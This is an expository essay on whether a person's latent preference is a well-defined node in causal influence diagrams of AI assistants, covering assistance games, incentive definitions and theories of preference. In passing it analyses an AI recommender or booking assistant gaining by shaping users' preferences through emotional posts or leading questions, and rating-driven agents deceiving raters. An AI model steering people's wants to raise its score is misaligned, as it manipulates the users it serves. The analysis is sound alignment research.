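# Whether a human's latent preference is a well-defined causal variable

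## Background on preferences in influence diagrams

Researchers who study AI agents often draw an agent's situation as a causal diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others. When the agent works for a person, the diagram often includes a preference node, a variable for what that person wants. This variable is latent, meaning that the agent cannot observe it directly and has to infer it from its supposed effects, which are the person's choices, answers and ratings. But psychologists who study judgment have gathered evidence that many preferences form only while someone is asking about them. If a given preference forms this way, it is unclear what the node refers to, and it is hard to say how learning what the person wants differs from changing it.

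### Nodes, arrows and equations

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1970s as a more compact alternative to decision trees, which need a separate branch for every combination of events. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* explains that a single influence diagram shows both the order of the decisions and the information behind them. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, analysts first used the diagrams in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf, where there were far too many possible scenarios for a tree, and to try to measure the value of the Defense Intelligence Agency's information.

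AI researchers use influence diagrams to predict what a trained system will do, whereas decision analysts used them to advise a person. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that picks posts to show a user and tries to get clicks. The choice of posts is a decision node. The clicks are a utility node, the quantity the agent tries to maximize, and no arrow leaves it. The user's political opinion is a structure node, meaning any variable that is neither a decision nor a utility. Arrows run from the posts to both the opinion and the clicks, and from the opinion to the clicks. The arrows may never form a loop.

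An arrow into a decision is an information link, which means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides. The agent can base its decision only on variables linked in this way. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar et al., 2019), which compares proposals for building safe artificial general intelligence, draws these links as dotted lines, decisions as squares and utilities as diamonds. All the other arrows stand for causes. Influence diagrams in general need not have causal meaning, so those that do are called causal influence diagrams. Their arrows are correct, according to the paper, if a path of arrows leads from X to Y exactly when a change to X from outside the system could affect Y.

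A structural causal model, a formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, turns the drawing into equations. In the example of the posts, with D for the posts, O for the opinion and U for the clicks, there are two:

O = f(D, e₁)

U = g(D, O, e₂)

The terms e₁ and e₂ represent whatever the modeller has left out, such as the user's upbringing or that morning's news. They are the only source of randomness, so once they have values, everything else can be calculated. The decision D has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, which is a rule for choosing posts based on what the agent can see.

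The expression do(X = x) means replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving the other equations unchanged. A soft intervention replaces the equation for X with a different equation instead of a constant. After do(O = o), the opinion no longer depends on the posts, and the clicks become g(D, o, e₂). Comparing the clicks for two different values of o gives the effect of opinion on clicks. This effect can differ a good deal from the observed association between strong opinions and clicks, because the posts may have produced both. Researchers can use such models to work out the value of information, which is how much better the agent could do by observing a variable before deciding, and the value of control, which is how much better it could do by setting the variable.

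One can write do(X = x) for any structure node X, whether or not anyone could carry out the intervention in the world. Being able to write it for a person's preference therefore does not show that anyone could set that preference to x.

### The preference as a hidden parameter

The user's opinion in the example lies downstream of the agent's decision. Models usually treat what a person wants differently, following the pattern set by *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. Before play starts, a draw from a probability distribution fixes the initial state of the world and a parameter θ (theta), which determines how much reward each outcome brings. The human sees θ, but the robot knows only the distribution it was drawn from. At each step, both see the current state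 and act, both collect the reward, each sees what the other did, and the world moves to its next state. The parameter is defined as "static", meaning that it does not change during the game.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. The preference θ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the value of paperclips relative to staples, so that p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Fifty of each is worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 paperclips are worth 90θ. A robot that knew θ would therefore make only paperclips when θ is above 5/9, only staples when it is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

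Suppose θ is 0.52. A human working alone would make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.04, because one paperclip and one staple would bring only 1. But if the robot starts by treating all values of θ as equally likely, and infers from the two paperclips that θ is above one half, its average estimate becomes 0.75. It then makes 90 paperclips, which this human values at 46.8. If the human instead made one of each, and the robot inferred that the human was nearly indifferent, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better by giving up 0.04 to show the robot this near-indifference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that acting as one would alone is not always part of the best joint plan.

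The human's action changes the robot's belief about θ but not θ itself, which is 0.52 both before and after the human acts.

In Everitt and colleagues' diagram of this game, the human's preference is a node with arrows to the human's actions and to every reward. In the diagram, no information link connects it to the robot's decisions, and nothing the robot does affects it. They include a similar node in their diagram of reward modelling, where the agent's reward comes from a model trained on human feedback. There, the preference affects the reward only through the feedback.

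Researchers now call these models assistance games, and recent ones still assume that the human knows an objective that the robot does not. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) starts from this assumption. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the idea up to a building game based on Minecraft, in which θ is the plan of an entire house and the assistant has to infer it from what the human builds. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Paired with a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the number of blocks the human had to place or break from about 200 to 158. Real players also needed fewer actions with its help. This is an impressive result about finding a hidden goal, but it is not evidence that people's goals exist in this form, because the experimenters supplied the goal. Each episode began with a house from a dataset, which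 the human could see and the assistant could not.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the human's preference change from round to round, but the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round, so the assistant's behaviour cannot alter it. The researchers also prove fundamental limits on how well an assistant can learn to help when an opponent chooses each new preference based on earlier rounds. A suggestible person is not an opponent, so this result does not rule out learning from people whose preferences respond to the conversation, but the paper's favourable guarantees assume that the conversation does not affect preferences.

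### What modellers gain from it

Because the robot's reward depends on a hidden parameter, it does better by learning about that parameter, and nobody has to program curiosity as a separate goal. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model to produce responses that people rate highly. A model rewarded for one response at a time has little reason to ask what the user meant.

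The latent preference θ also provides a standard for judging the agent. People can give high ratings to unhelpful work if the work fools them, so an agent that aims at ratings has an incentive to deceive. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that in an assistance game the agent's performance depends on the true latent reward, so it gains nothing by fooling the human. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues make the standard exact. Their benchmark is the reward that the best possible pair of strategies would have earned given the human's actual preferences, so it would be undefined without θ. They measure how far the human and assistant fall short of a set fraction of this benchmark. With their algorithms, the average shortfall per round from about 63% of the benchmark shrinks towards zero as play goes on.

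As a common cause, a latent preference would also explain why a person's separate pieces of feedback tend to agree with one another even when none of them caused the others. Everitt and colleagues note that a modeller therefore cannot leave the preference out of the diagram for reward modelling, although some other variables can safely be omitted.

These are real advantages, and the standard for judging ratings is probably the hardest to give up. But a rating can be mistaken only if the human has a latent preference that the rating could fail to match.

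### Whether the preference is there before the question

Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to express a preference, such as asking a question, offering a choice between two options, or requesting a rating out of ten. A diagram with a fixed preference node assumes that the preference has a value before elicitation and that elicitation can reveal this value without creating it. Both assumptions also appear outside assistance games. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that work which aims AI systems at "human rewards" treats preferences as static, complete and independent of context, whereas people construct them from reasons and values.

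In *Anomalies*, Tversky and Thaler (1990) illustrate the alternatives with an old baseball joke about three umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them.

The umpire who calls them as he sees them represents the view that values exist, as body temperature does, and that people report them as well as they can, perhaps with bias. The formula that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify as the most common model of choice in machine learning and alignment comes close to this view. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person picks the best option more reliably. Changing β changes how reliably choices reflect the utilities but leaves the utilities the same.

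One view holds that people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning models the human this way, since the human observes the reward parameter θ.

The remaining umpire's view is that people commonly construct their preferences when asked about them, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind, rather than recalling settled ones from memory. Neither the choice formula nor the office-supplies game can represent this, because both assume that a utility already exists.

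Tversky and Thaler judged that the research they had reviewed fitted this last view best. Slovic opens a longer review, *The Construction of Preference*, by quoting the umpires and reaches much the same conclusion, largely because people who choose one gamble over another will often put a higher price on the one they turned down. This pattern violates procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking yield the same order of preference. If the order of preferences depends on how people are asked, Slovic asks, "in what sense do they exist?" Both reviews qualify the claim, one with "commonly" and the other with "often", which leaves room for preferences that existed before anyone asked, such as a preference for quiet in someone who has never been able to sleep through street noise.

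### A traveller and two hotels

An assistant is booking a room for a traveller and can choose between a quiet hotel and a lively one. The traveller has never stayed in either. Before booking, the assistant may ask whether the traveller would like a good night's rest after the journey, or it may instead ask whether the traveller would like plenty to do right outside the door. The booking is good if the hotel suits what the traveller wants.

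The usual diagram has a preference node with arrows to the traveller's answer and the utility. The wording of the question also has an arrow to the answer, since wording can affect what people say. An information link runs from the answer to the booking.

Suppose this traveller would say "quiet" to the question about rest and "lively" to the question about stepping out. If preferences are like body temperature, one of the questions gives a false reading, and the assistant should find out which and use the other. If they are like the multiplication table, the different answers are puzzling, because a traveller who knew the answer would have given it both times, barring a misunderstanding. If the traveller forms the preference on the spot, neither answer is false. There was no fact before the question for the booking to match, and by choosing the wording the assistant has partly chosen the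 standard for its own success. If the lively hotel is easier to book, an assistant scored on what the traveller wants after the question could ask about stepping out, book the lively hotel and get a perfect score.

A traveller who arrived wanting quiet but changed their mind because of the second question would give the same two answers. In that case the assistant changed an existing preference. The answers alone do not distinguish this traveller from one who had no preference until the assistant asked.

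## What the diagram assumes when it contains a preference

The usual diagram of the hotel booking has no arrow from the question to the traveller's preference. If the question forms or changes the preference, that arrow should be there, and its presence determines whether the assistant can shape what the traveller wants or only discover it. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, defines four ways in which a variable can matter to an agent and proves rules for telling from the arrows alone which of them are possible. The three that matter here are value of information, value of control and the instrumental control incentive. A variable can have an instrumental control incentive only if it is downstream of the agent's decision, and value of information only if it is not. A modeller who draws a preference node therefore assumes something about how the preference comes about.

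### Value of information

Everitt and colleagues develop the definitions using the example of the system that picks posts to attract clicks. Their full diagram divides the user's opinions into two nodes, original opinions (held before seeing the posts) and influenced opinions (held afterwards). Arrows run from the original opinions to the influenced opinions and to a model of the user's opinions, which the system uses to pick the posts. The other arrows are the same as in the simpler diagram, with the influenced opinions replacing the single opinion node.

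Suppose the system could look at the original opinions directly. To find out what this would be worth, add an information link from the original opinions to the choice of posts, leave the rest of the model alone, and work out the highest expected number of clicks the system can now get. Then remove the link and work it out again. For any variable X and decision D:

value of information = (best expected utility with the link X → D) − (best expected utility without it)

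Decision analysts also call this the value of clairvoyance, as *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) notes. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a small example. X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent earns 1 if its decision matches X and nothing otherwise. An agent that sees X earns 1 every time, while one that doesn't earns 0.5 on average whatever it does, so the value of information is 0.5. Both figures assume that the agent makes the best use of what it sees, so the comparison would mean little for an agent that could not adapt its policy to new information.

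The definition has one restriction: X must not be a descendant of D, meaning that no path of arrows may lead from D to X. This matters a great deal for preferences. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat to become fit. One can ask what the system would gain by observing the user's physical activity, which it knows only through a step counter, but not what it would gain by observing the resulting fitness before making the recommendation. Fitness depends on the recommendation, so an information link from fitness back to the recommendation would create a forbidden loop.

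For variables that pass this test, the arrows show whether a positive value of information is possible. Information can travel along an arrow in either direction, since wet ground is evidence of rain just as rain is a reason to expect wet ground. Three patterns determine whether it gets through:

- In a chain, A → B → C, information passes between A and C unless the agent already knows B.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, the same holds.
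- In a collider, A → B ← C, information passes only if the agent knows B or something downstream of B.

Two variables are d-separated if no path between them lets information through. The rule is to treat D and everything the agent already observes (apart from X) as known, and then check whether X is d-separated from every utility that D can affect. If it is, X has no value of information in any model with these arrows. If it isn't, X has value of information in at least one such model.

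The original opinions pass, because the path from them through the influenced opinions to the clicks is open. The system's model of the user's opinions also passes, because it carries information about the original opinions. But if the system could see the original opinions, the model would be of no use to it, because every open path from the model to the clicks runs through the original opinions.

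The influenced opinions are the ones the user will hold when deciding whether to click. Because they are downstream of the posts, their value of information for the choice of posts is undefined.

### Value of control and the control incentive

Value of control is the gain from being able to set a variable. Let the agent choose a new equation g for X as well as its own policy π. X has positive value of control if

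max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U after replacing X's equation with g]

where E[U] is expected utility. The graphical rule is simpler than the one for information, because influence travels only forwards along arrows. First delete any information link that cannot tell the agent anything useful. X can then have value of control exactly when a path of arrows leads from X to a utility.

In the recommender diagram, every node except the decision meets this condition, including the original opinions, which the system cannot affect. Value of control therefore measures what an agent would like to set if it could, which is often very different from what it will try to change. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) points out that a chess program would always benefit from making its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could make that happen.

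The instrumental control incentive adds the missing condition that the agent's decision can reach the variable. Let X_d be the value that X would take if the agent chose d. Now imagine that X takes this value while everything else responds to the decision the agent really makes, and write U(X_d) for the resulting utility. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative d gives

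E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

given what the agent observes. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain this by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other has all the remaining effects. If changing the first copy would change the expected utility, the agent has an incentive to control X.

According to the graphical rule, such an incentive is possible exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision to X and on to a utility. The influenced opinions lie on such a path, but the original opinions do not. The system might, for example, pick posts that stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. Carey and Langlois's paper quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell making a similar point about social media, that a learning system can make its users more predictable.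 The incentive requires both the arrow from the posts to the influenced opinions and the arrow from those opinions to the clicks. A designer can remove the second arrow by scoring the system against a frozen model of the user's original preferences, though the posts may still change the user's mind.

An agent with no control incentive on a variable may still affect it as a side effect of pursuing something else. For example, the most persuasive videos might also be the ones a user was already most likely to click, in which case a recommender would change the user's preferences without gaining anything from the change. In the comments on Gorman's post *Counterfactual control incentives*, one of the researchers behind the concept agreed that such side effects are possible. The researchers had added the word "instrumental" to the name to make this clearer. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal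 Models* (Carey, 2024) defines side effects separately, as impact incentives. An impact incentive is present when every optimal policy moves a variable more than a set distance from where a baseline policy would have left it.

All these graphical rules are more reliable for ruling incentives out than for finding them. If the path is missing, the incentive is absent whatever numbers the model uses. A path makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee it, and Carey notes that researchers have yet to establish how often the incentive is present when the path is. The arrows also don't show how strong an incentive is.

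### Naming the decision

A variable can have value of information for a decision only if it is not downstream of that decision, and it can have a control incentive only if it is downstream, so no variable can have both for the same decision. If a preference node has value of information for some decision, the modeller has assumed that the preference already has a value when the agent decides and that the decision does not change it.

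The recommender diagram avoids this by having two nodes, one for the user's opinions before seeing the posts and one for their opinions afterward. This works well if the user had opinions beforehand. A commenter on Gorman's post pointed out that the diagram also assumes the system has a fairly accurate model of those original opinions, which would be hard to build from one person's past clicks. Pooling the clicks of many similar users would help, but it would then be hard to separate people's original opinions from their later ones. If a preference forms only when someone asks about it, more data would not solve the problem, because there is nothing for the "original" node to represent.

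The hotel assistant, however, chooses a question first and a hotel later. If the question forms the traveller's preference, the preference is downstream of the question but not of the booking. The assistant can then have a control incentive on the preference when it chooses the question, and the same preference can have value of information when it chooses the hotel. The claim that the assistant "wants to learn the preference" could be true of the booking but not of the question, so any statement about information or control has to specify which decision it concerns.

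The definitions in *Agent Incentives* cover a single decision. One of two common ways to apply them to several decisions is to merge the decisions into a single choice of policy, here a plan for both asking and booking. Everitt and Fox warn in their post that the merged version no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to. In the hotel case, merging also puts a preference formed by the question downstream of the decision. The preference's value of information is then undefined, and the fact that the answer helps with the booking can no longer be expressed.

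The other way is to look at one decision at a time and treat the rest as ordinary variables. Carey proves that if the graphical rule for a control incentive then fails, no policy for the other decisions can create the incentive. If the rule is satisfied, the incentive may still depend on how the agent makes those other decisions. Carey's example is a two-digit combination lock that opens at 9-9. An agent that has entered 9 as the first digit has an incentive to control the second, but an agent that has entered 8 has none, because the lock will stay shut whatever the second digit is.

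Van Merwijk and colleagues prove a complete graphical rule for value of information in diagrams with several decisions, provided the diagrams are "soluble". *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) summarizes this condition as requiring that earlier decisions, and what the agent saw when making them, hold no relevant information that the agent lacks at a later decision. The hotel diagram satisfies the condition if the assistant knows both the answer and the wording of the question when it books. The condition can fail if one program asks the question and passes only the word "quiet" to another program that books the room, since "quiet" may mean different things after different questions.

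### Three models of the same answers

Much depends on where the preference node goes, as a numerical example shows. Suppose giving the quiet hotel to a traveller who wants quiet is worth 1 to the assistant, giving a lively hotel to a traveller who wants one is worth 0.6, and a mismatch is worth 0. If the assistant asks no question, half of travellers turn out to want quiet. The assistant can ask a neutral question, to which 50% of travellers answer "quiet", or a leading question about a good night's rest, to which 80% do. At least three models fit these figures.

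In model (a), the biased-report model, each traveller has a fixed preference before the assistant says anything. Travellers answer the neutral question accurately. When asked the leading question, everyone who wants a quiet hotel says "quiet", and so do 60% of those who want a lively one, so 80% of all travellers say "quiet" (50% + 30%). The preference and the wording both have arrows to the answer, and no arrow connects the wording to the preference.

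In model (b), the question forms a preference that lasts until the end of the stay. Half of travellers come to want quiet after the neutral wording, and 80% do after the leading wording. Travellers report their new preference accurately. The arrows run from the wording to the preference and from the preference to the answer.

In model (c), travellers answer with whatever comes to mind. The preference that counts forms on arrival, perhaps because of the weather or a tiring journey. Half of travellers then want quiet, whatever they said before and whichever hotel the assistant booked. An arrow runs from the wording to the answer, but no path carries information from the answer to the arrival preference.

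Model (a) is natural for anyone who thinks of preferences as being like body temperature. Research on constructed preferences supports something closer to (b) or (c), depending on how long a constructed preference lasts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this research to the people who compare AI responses for training, whose answers may change with what is salient when they are asked. If nothing formed at that moment lasts, their answers are like those in (c). *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also holds that preferences in new contexts form through reflection, but it cites consumer research in which prompting people to think about trade-offs made their stated preferences more stable. That is more encouraging for (b), although a stable statement before a trip doesn't establish a stable preference during it.

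### What each question is worth

If the assistant doesn't ask a question, it should book the quiet hotel for everyone. Out of 100 travellers, 50 want that hotel and gain 1 each, for an average of 0.50 per traveller. Booking the lively hotel for everyone would yield only 50 × 0.6 = 30, an average of 0.30.

The neutral question reveals the preference exactly in both (a) and (b). The assistant books the quiet hotel for the 50 who say "quiet" and the lively one for the other 50. The total is 50 + 30 = 80, an average of 0.80 per person.

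The two models give different results for the leading question. In (a), 80 travellers say "quiet" but only 50 of them want it. Booking them the quiet hotel is still better, because it yields 50, while the lively one would yield 30 × 0.6 = 18. The 20 who say "lively" all want it and add 12, so the total is 62, or 0.62 each. In (b), all 80 who say "quiet" now want it, which yields 80. The other 20 again add 12, for an average of 0.92.

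In (c), half of those who say "quiet" will want quiet on arrival, and so will half of those who say "lively", so the best policy is to ignore the answer and book the quiet hotel for everyone. The average is 0.50 after either question.

| Model | Neutral question | Leading question | No question |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Fixed preference, biased report | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| (b) Lasting preference formed by the question | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
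| (c) Preference formed on arrival | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The assistant does best to ask the neutral question in (a) and the leading question in (b). In (c) asking gains nothing, so if it took any time or annoyed the traveller at all, the assistant would do better not to ask.

The models differ over the 30 in every 100 travellers who say "quiet" to the leading question but would have said "lively" to the neutral one. In (a), each of them gets the wrong hotel and loses 0.6, which accounts for the fall from 0.80 to 0.62. In (b), each of them has come to want the quiet hotel and gets it, so each receives a value of 1 instead of 0.6, which accounts for the rise from 0.80 to 0.92.

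The leading question's whole advantage in (b) comes from changing what travellers want. Its answer is no more informative there than in (a). Suppose the assistant asks the leading question but has to book without seeing the answer. It books the quiet hotel for everyone and averages 0.50 in (a) and 0.80 in (b). Seeing the answer adds 0.12 in both models, whereas seeing the answer to the neutral question adds 0.30 in both. The leading question's answer is therefore less useful for the booking than the neutral question's, by the same amount in each model.

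There is an instrumental control incentive on the preference in (b) but not in (a). If the assistant in (b) will book whatever the traveller asks for, the leading question is optimal and yields an average of 0.92. If the assistant still asks that question but each traveller's preference is what it would have been after the neutral one, travellers report that preference, the assistant books accordingly, and the average is 0.80. The incentive exists because the two averages differ. In (a) the same substitution changes nothing, because the preference is the same after either question. The assistant in (a) would still benefit from making every traveller want quiet, which would raise its average from 0.80 to 1, but its choice of question cannot do this.

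Small changes to the set-up can remove or reverse the incentive in (b) without changing any arrows in the diagram. If a lively match were also worth 1, the assistant would average 1 after either question and would have no reason to favour one preference over another. If the quiet hotel were full and the assistant had to book the lively one for everybody, the leading question would yield 20 × 0.6 = 12 per hundred travellers and the neutral question 50 × 0.6 = 30. The assistant would then do better with the neutral question, and better still with one that led people to want a lively hotel.

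The 0.92 also depends on choosing a utility that counts a traveller whom the assistant has steered towards quiet the same as one who would have wanted quiet anyway. Under that utility, the leading question is the best one in (b), so an assistant that maximizes the utility will ask that question. People who object to this are objecting to the utility, since the assistant is not mistaken about what the traveller now wants.

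An assistant may be unsure which model is right. If it considers only (a) and (b), it loses 0.18 by asking the leading question when (a) is true and gains 0.12 when (b) is true. It should therefore ask the leading question if it puts the probability of (b) above 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.12), which is 60%. Under model (c), an assistant that trusts the answers does worse than one that never asks. Booking whatever the traveller says averages 0.40 after the neutral question and 0.46 after the leading one, while booking quiet every time averages 0.50.

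More answers of the same kind would not help the assistant decide among the three models. All three predict 50% "quiet" to the neutral question and 80% to the leading one, so even after a million travellers have each answered one question, the assistant should give each model the same probability as at the start. It would need a different kind of evidence, such as what the same travellers say when asked again.

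## Deciding what the preference node stands for

All three models of the hotel booking contain a variable for what the traveller wants. The averages are the same whatever that variable stands for, but whether the arrows are correct depends on what it stands for. An arrow from the preference to a choice is correct only if changing the preference from outside could change the choice. Under some meanings of "preference", nobody could make such a change, because the preference includes the choice.

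People use the word "preference" loosely. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, notes that they ask about preferences by asking which option someone would choose, which they like better, or which they think would be better. The answers can differ. A traveller might like the lively hotel better, think the quiet one would be better before an early meeting, and choose the lively one out of habit.

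### A mental state or a judgment

Most diagrams with a preference node seem to assume that a preference is a mental state that helps cause a person's actions. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend this view, which they call mentalism, by appeal to ordinary scientific practice. They argue that the best theories of decision-making all contain something that plays a preference's role of motivating action. Scientists in other fields provisionally accept as real whatever their best theories require. The standard theory of particle physics, for example, required the Higgs boson long before anyone detected one. Economists should therefore accept preferences as real too, unless they have reason to doubt the theories.

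Dietrich and List also discuss the economist Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest. The guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when the large one is gone. No single ranking of the apples produces both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, or may have a complicated preference about which apple to take in which company. Both explanations fit the choices, but they differ about what is going on in the guest's mind and could lead to different predictions about what the guest would say or do elsewhere.

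This is a good reason to think that people have preferences of some kind, but it is much weaker support for a node for one traveller's preference between two hotels they have never seen. If, according to the best theory of judgment, people form such preferences when asked, then the same argument supports a node that gets its value after the question.

Hausman takes a preference to be a more specific mental state, a total comparative evaluation (Beck 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*). This is a judgment that one option is better than another once everything the person considers relevant has been given its due weight. A ranking of hotels by noise alone would be only a partial evaluation. *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) disputes this account and argues that economists can do without an explicit definition.

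A modeller who adopts Hausman's definition assumes that the traveller has at some point weighed noise against price, location and other features, however hastily. A traveller who has never compared the two hotels has probably not done this before the assistant asks. The word "total" in the definition causes another problem. If the judgment already includes every influence on the choice except beliefs and practical limits, nobody can choose against it, and Beck points out that "people choose what they prefer" becomes almost true by definition. A modeller who wants the arrow to be an ordinary empirical claim would do better with a narrower judgment that habit or temptation can override.

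### A pattern of choices

Behaviourists in economics hold that a preference is just a pattern in what someone chooses. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, whom Dietrich and List criticize, treat two theories as equivalent if they have the same implications for choices. This view is practical because choices are most of what economists can observe, and it doesn't require them to infer a hidden state. It also lets the same theory cover people who deliberate and people who act on impulse. Beck, who rejects behaviourism, replies that mentalists can have this generality too if they define a preference by its role and leave the mechanism open.

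The philosopher Johanna Thoma, whose work Beck discusses, makes an argument that is more troublesome for the preference node. For example, someone might drink coffee one day because they like the taste, and tea the next because they have an important meeting and want to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, an economist has to rank very specific options, such as "coffee on a day with an important meeting". But there is little evidence that people form attitudes to such specific options before they choose. They like coffee, they also want to stay calm, and the meeting brings the second desire to mind. People can choose this way without having a mental state that ranks every option in every circumstance.

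Beck answers that the preference could be the whole mechanism that produces coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings, whether or not the person is aware of all of it. This seems right as a defence of mentalism. But that mechanism responds to the circumstances of the day, so a modeller cannot replace it with one fixed ranking of coffee and tea.

The behaviourist's position has two serious problems. One is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In *Preferences*, Guala imagines two people who both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, while Tony would rather eat at Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly thinks it is closed. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences.

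The other problem, which matters more for a causal diagram, is that a pattern cannot cause the choices that make it up. Suppose P is the share of a traveller's last ten bookings that were at quiet hotels, and eight of the ten were, so P is 0.8. The intervention do(P = 0.5) is contradictory because it sets P to 0.5 but leaves the equations for the bookings alone, and the eight quiet bookings they produce make P 0.8. The relation between the bookings and P is constitutive, meaning that it holds because of what P is. If it were causal, one could at least imagine changing the cause and waiting to see what happens to the effect.

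P can still have effects. If the assistant calculates P and uses it to make the eleventh booking, the arrow from P to that decision is an ordinary causal arrow. It would be a mistake to draw an arrow from P to any of the ten bookings it summarizes.

A behaviourist could reply that early choices cause later ones. Beck considers a reply of this kind and asks what would follow if someone changed only the first choice. Suppose a glitch turns the traveller's click on the quiet hotel into a booking at the lively one. Whatever made the traveller click is still there, and will tend to produce the same click next time. To change both clicks, someone would have to change whatever causes them, which is what a mentalist means by the preference.

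### A disposition to choose

Guala thinks that preferences are dispositions to choose, given certain beliefs, and that they are not behaviour and not always mental states. A system has a disposition to do something in certain circumstances if its causal properties make it do that thing when those circumstances arise. Salt, for example, is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water.

Different mechanisms can produce the same disposition. Tony once felt sick after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time, his stomach turned. The second time, he remembered the illness and decided against it. By the third, refusing had become a habit. The mechanism does not have to be psychological. A hiring committee that votes on candidates two at a time can prefer Smith to Jones, Jones to Brown and Brown to Smith because of its voting rule, even though every member has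 a consistent ranking.

A disposition suits a preference node better than a pattern of choices does, because a traveller can have a disposition before anyone asks a question. Dispositions also fit constructed preferences surprisingly well. A traveller who would say "quiet" if asked about rest and "lively" if asked about going out has both dispositions all along. But a single fixed node needs one disposition that holds for either wording, and this traveller doesn't have one.

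The arrow from a disposition to a choice is still not an ordinary causal arrow, because being disposed to book the quiet hotel partly means that the traveller would book it if offered both. Guala recalls Molière's joke about explaining why opium makes people sleep by its power to make people sleep. Opium's chemistry causes the sleep, just as Tony's nausea, memory or habit causes the refusal. A modeller who wants a causal arrow should draw it from this underlying basis. If the basis varies, it is unclear which part of it an intervention on the preference would change.

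Mentalists may face the same difficulty. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that hypotheses like Dietrich and List's, which identify mental states by the role they play, amount to hypotheses about dispositions that link inputs to outputs. One way to resist this argument is to compare a preference to a virus. Doctors can identify a virus as whatever is causing an outbreak, and it is still a cause because it also has a structure they can study in other ways. A preference would be a cause in the same sense if researchers had evidence of it beyond the choice it is supposed to explain.

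### One variable behind several answers

Psychologists often look for such evidence by asking several questions. Suppose the assistant asks travellers to rate how far they agree with the statements "I want a quiet room", "I would rather not have a bar downstairs" and "I would pay extra for thick walls". The average of the three ratings is a statistical summary which, like P, consists of the answers and so cannot cause them. But if the ratings tend to rise and fall together, they may seem to have a single latent variable as their common cause.

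The usual model for this is the one-factor model. After rescaling each rating to have mean 0 and variance 1, it gives rating Xᵢ as

Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

where η (eta) is the latent variable, the loading λᵢ is how strongly that rating depends on η, and εᵢ is noise. In the standard version the noise in one rating is independent of η and of the noise in the others. The ratings are then locally independent: among travellers with the same η, one rating carries no information about another. On the common-cause reading, η causes all three ratings, and this is the only reason they are correlated.

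If η also has variance 1, the covariance between two ratings is the product of their loadings. Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for the quiet room, 0.6 for the bar and 0.4 for the thick walls. The covariances are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. A researcher can recover the loadings from the covariances alone. For the quiet room, λ² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so λ = 0.8. But three covariances are just enough to determine three loadings. The model therefore fits any three positively correlated ratings perfectly unless a loading comes out impossibly large, so a perfect fit here is almost no evidence of a common cause.

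A good fit is harder to achieve with more questions, but it still does not show that η causes anything. In *Network Psychometrics*, Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016) describe a rival model in which the variables behind people's answers affect one another. For instance, sleep problems may lead to a loss of energy, which may lead to low self-esteem, without a single underlying depression producing all three. In the hotel case, a traveller who has just asked for a quiet room may object to the bar to be consistent. For yes-or-no answers, Epskamp and colleagues show that a class of these network models gives every combination of answers exactly the same probability as a class of latent variable models does. As with the three hotel models, more answers of the same kind cannot distinguish between two such equivalent models.

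### Testing for a single route

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, get further by using variables other than the answers. They call the one-factor model *structural* if anything that affects the answers does so only through η, and the answers themselves have no effect on later events. A causal graph makes this assumption if it has arrows from a preference node to several answers and no other arrows into or out of those answers.

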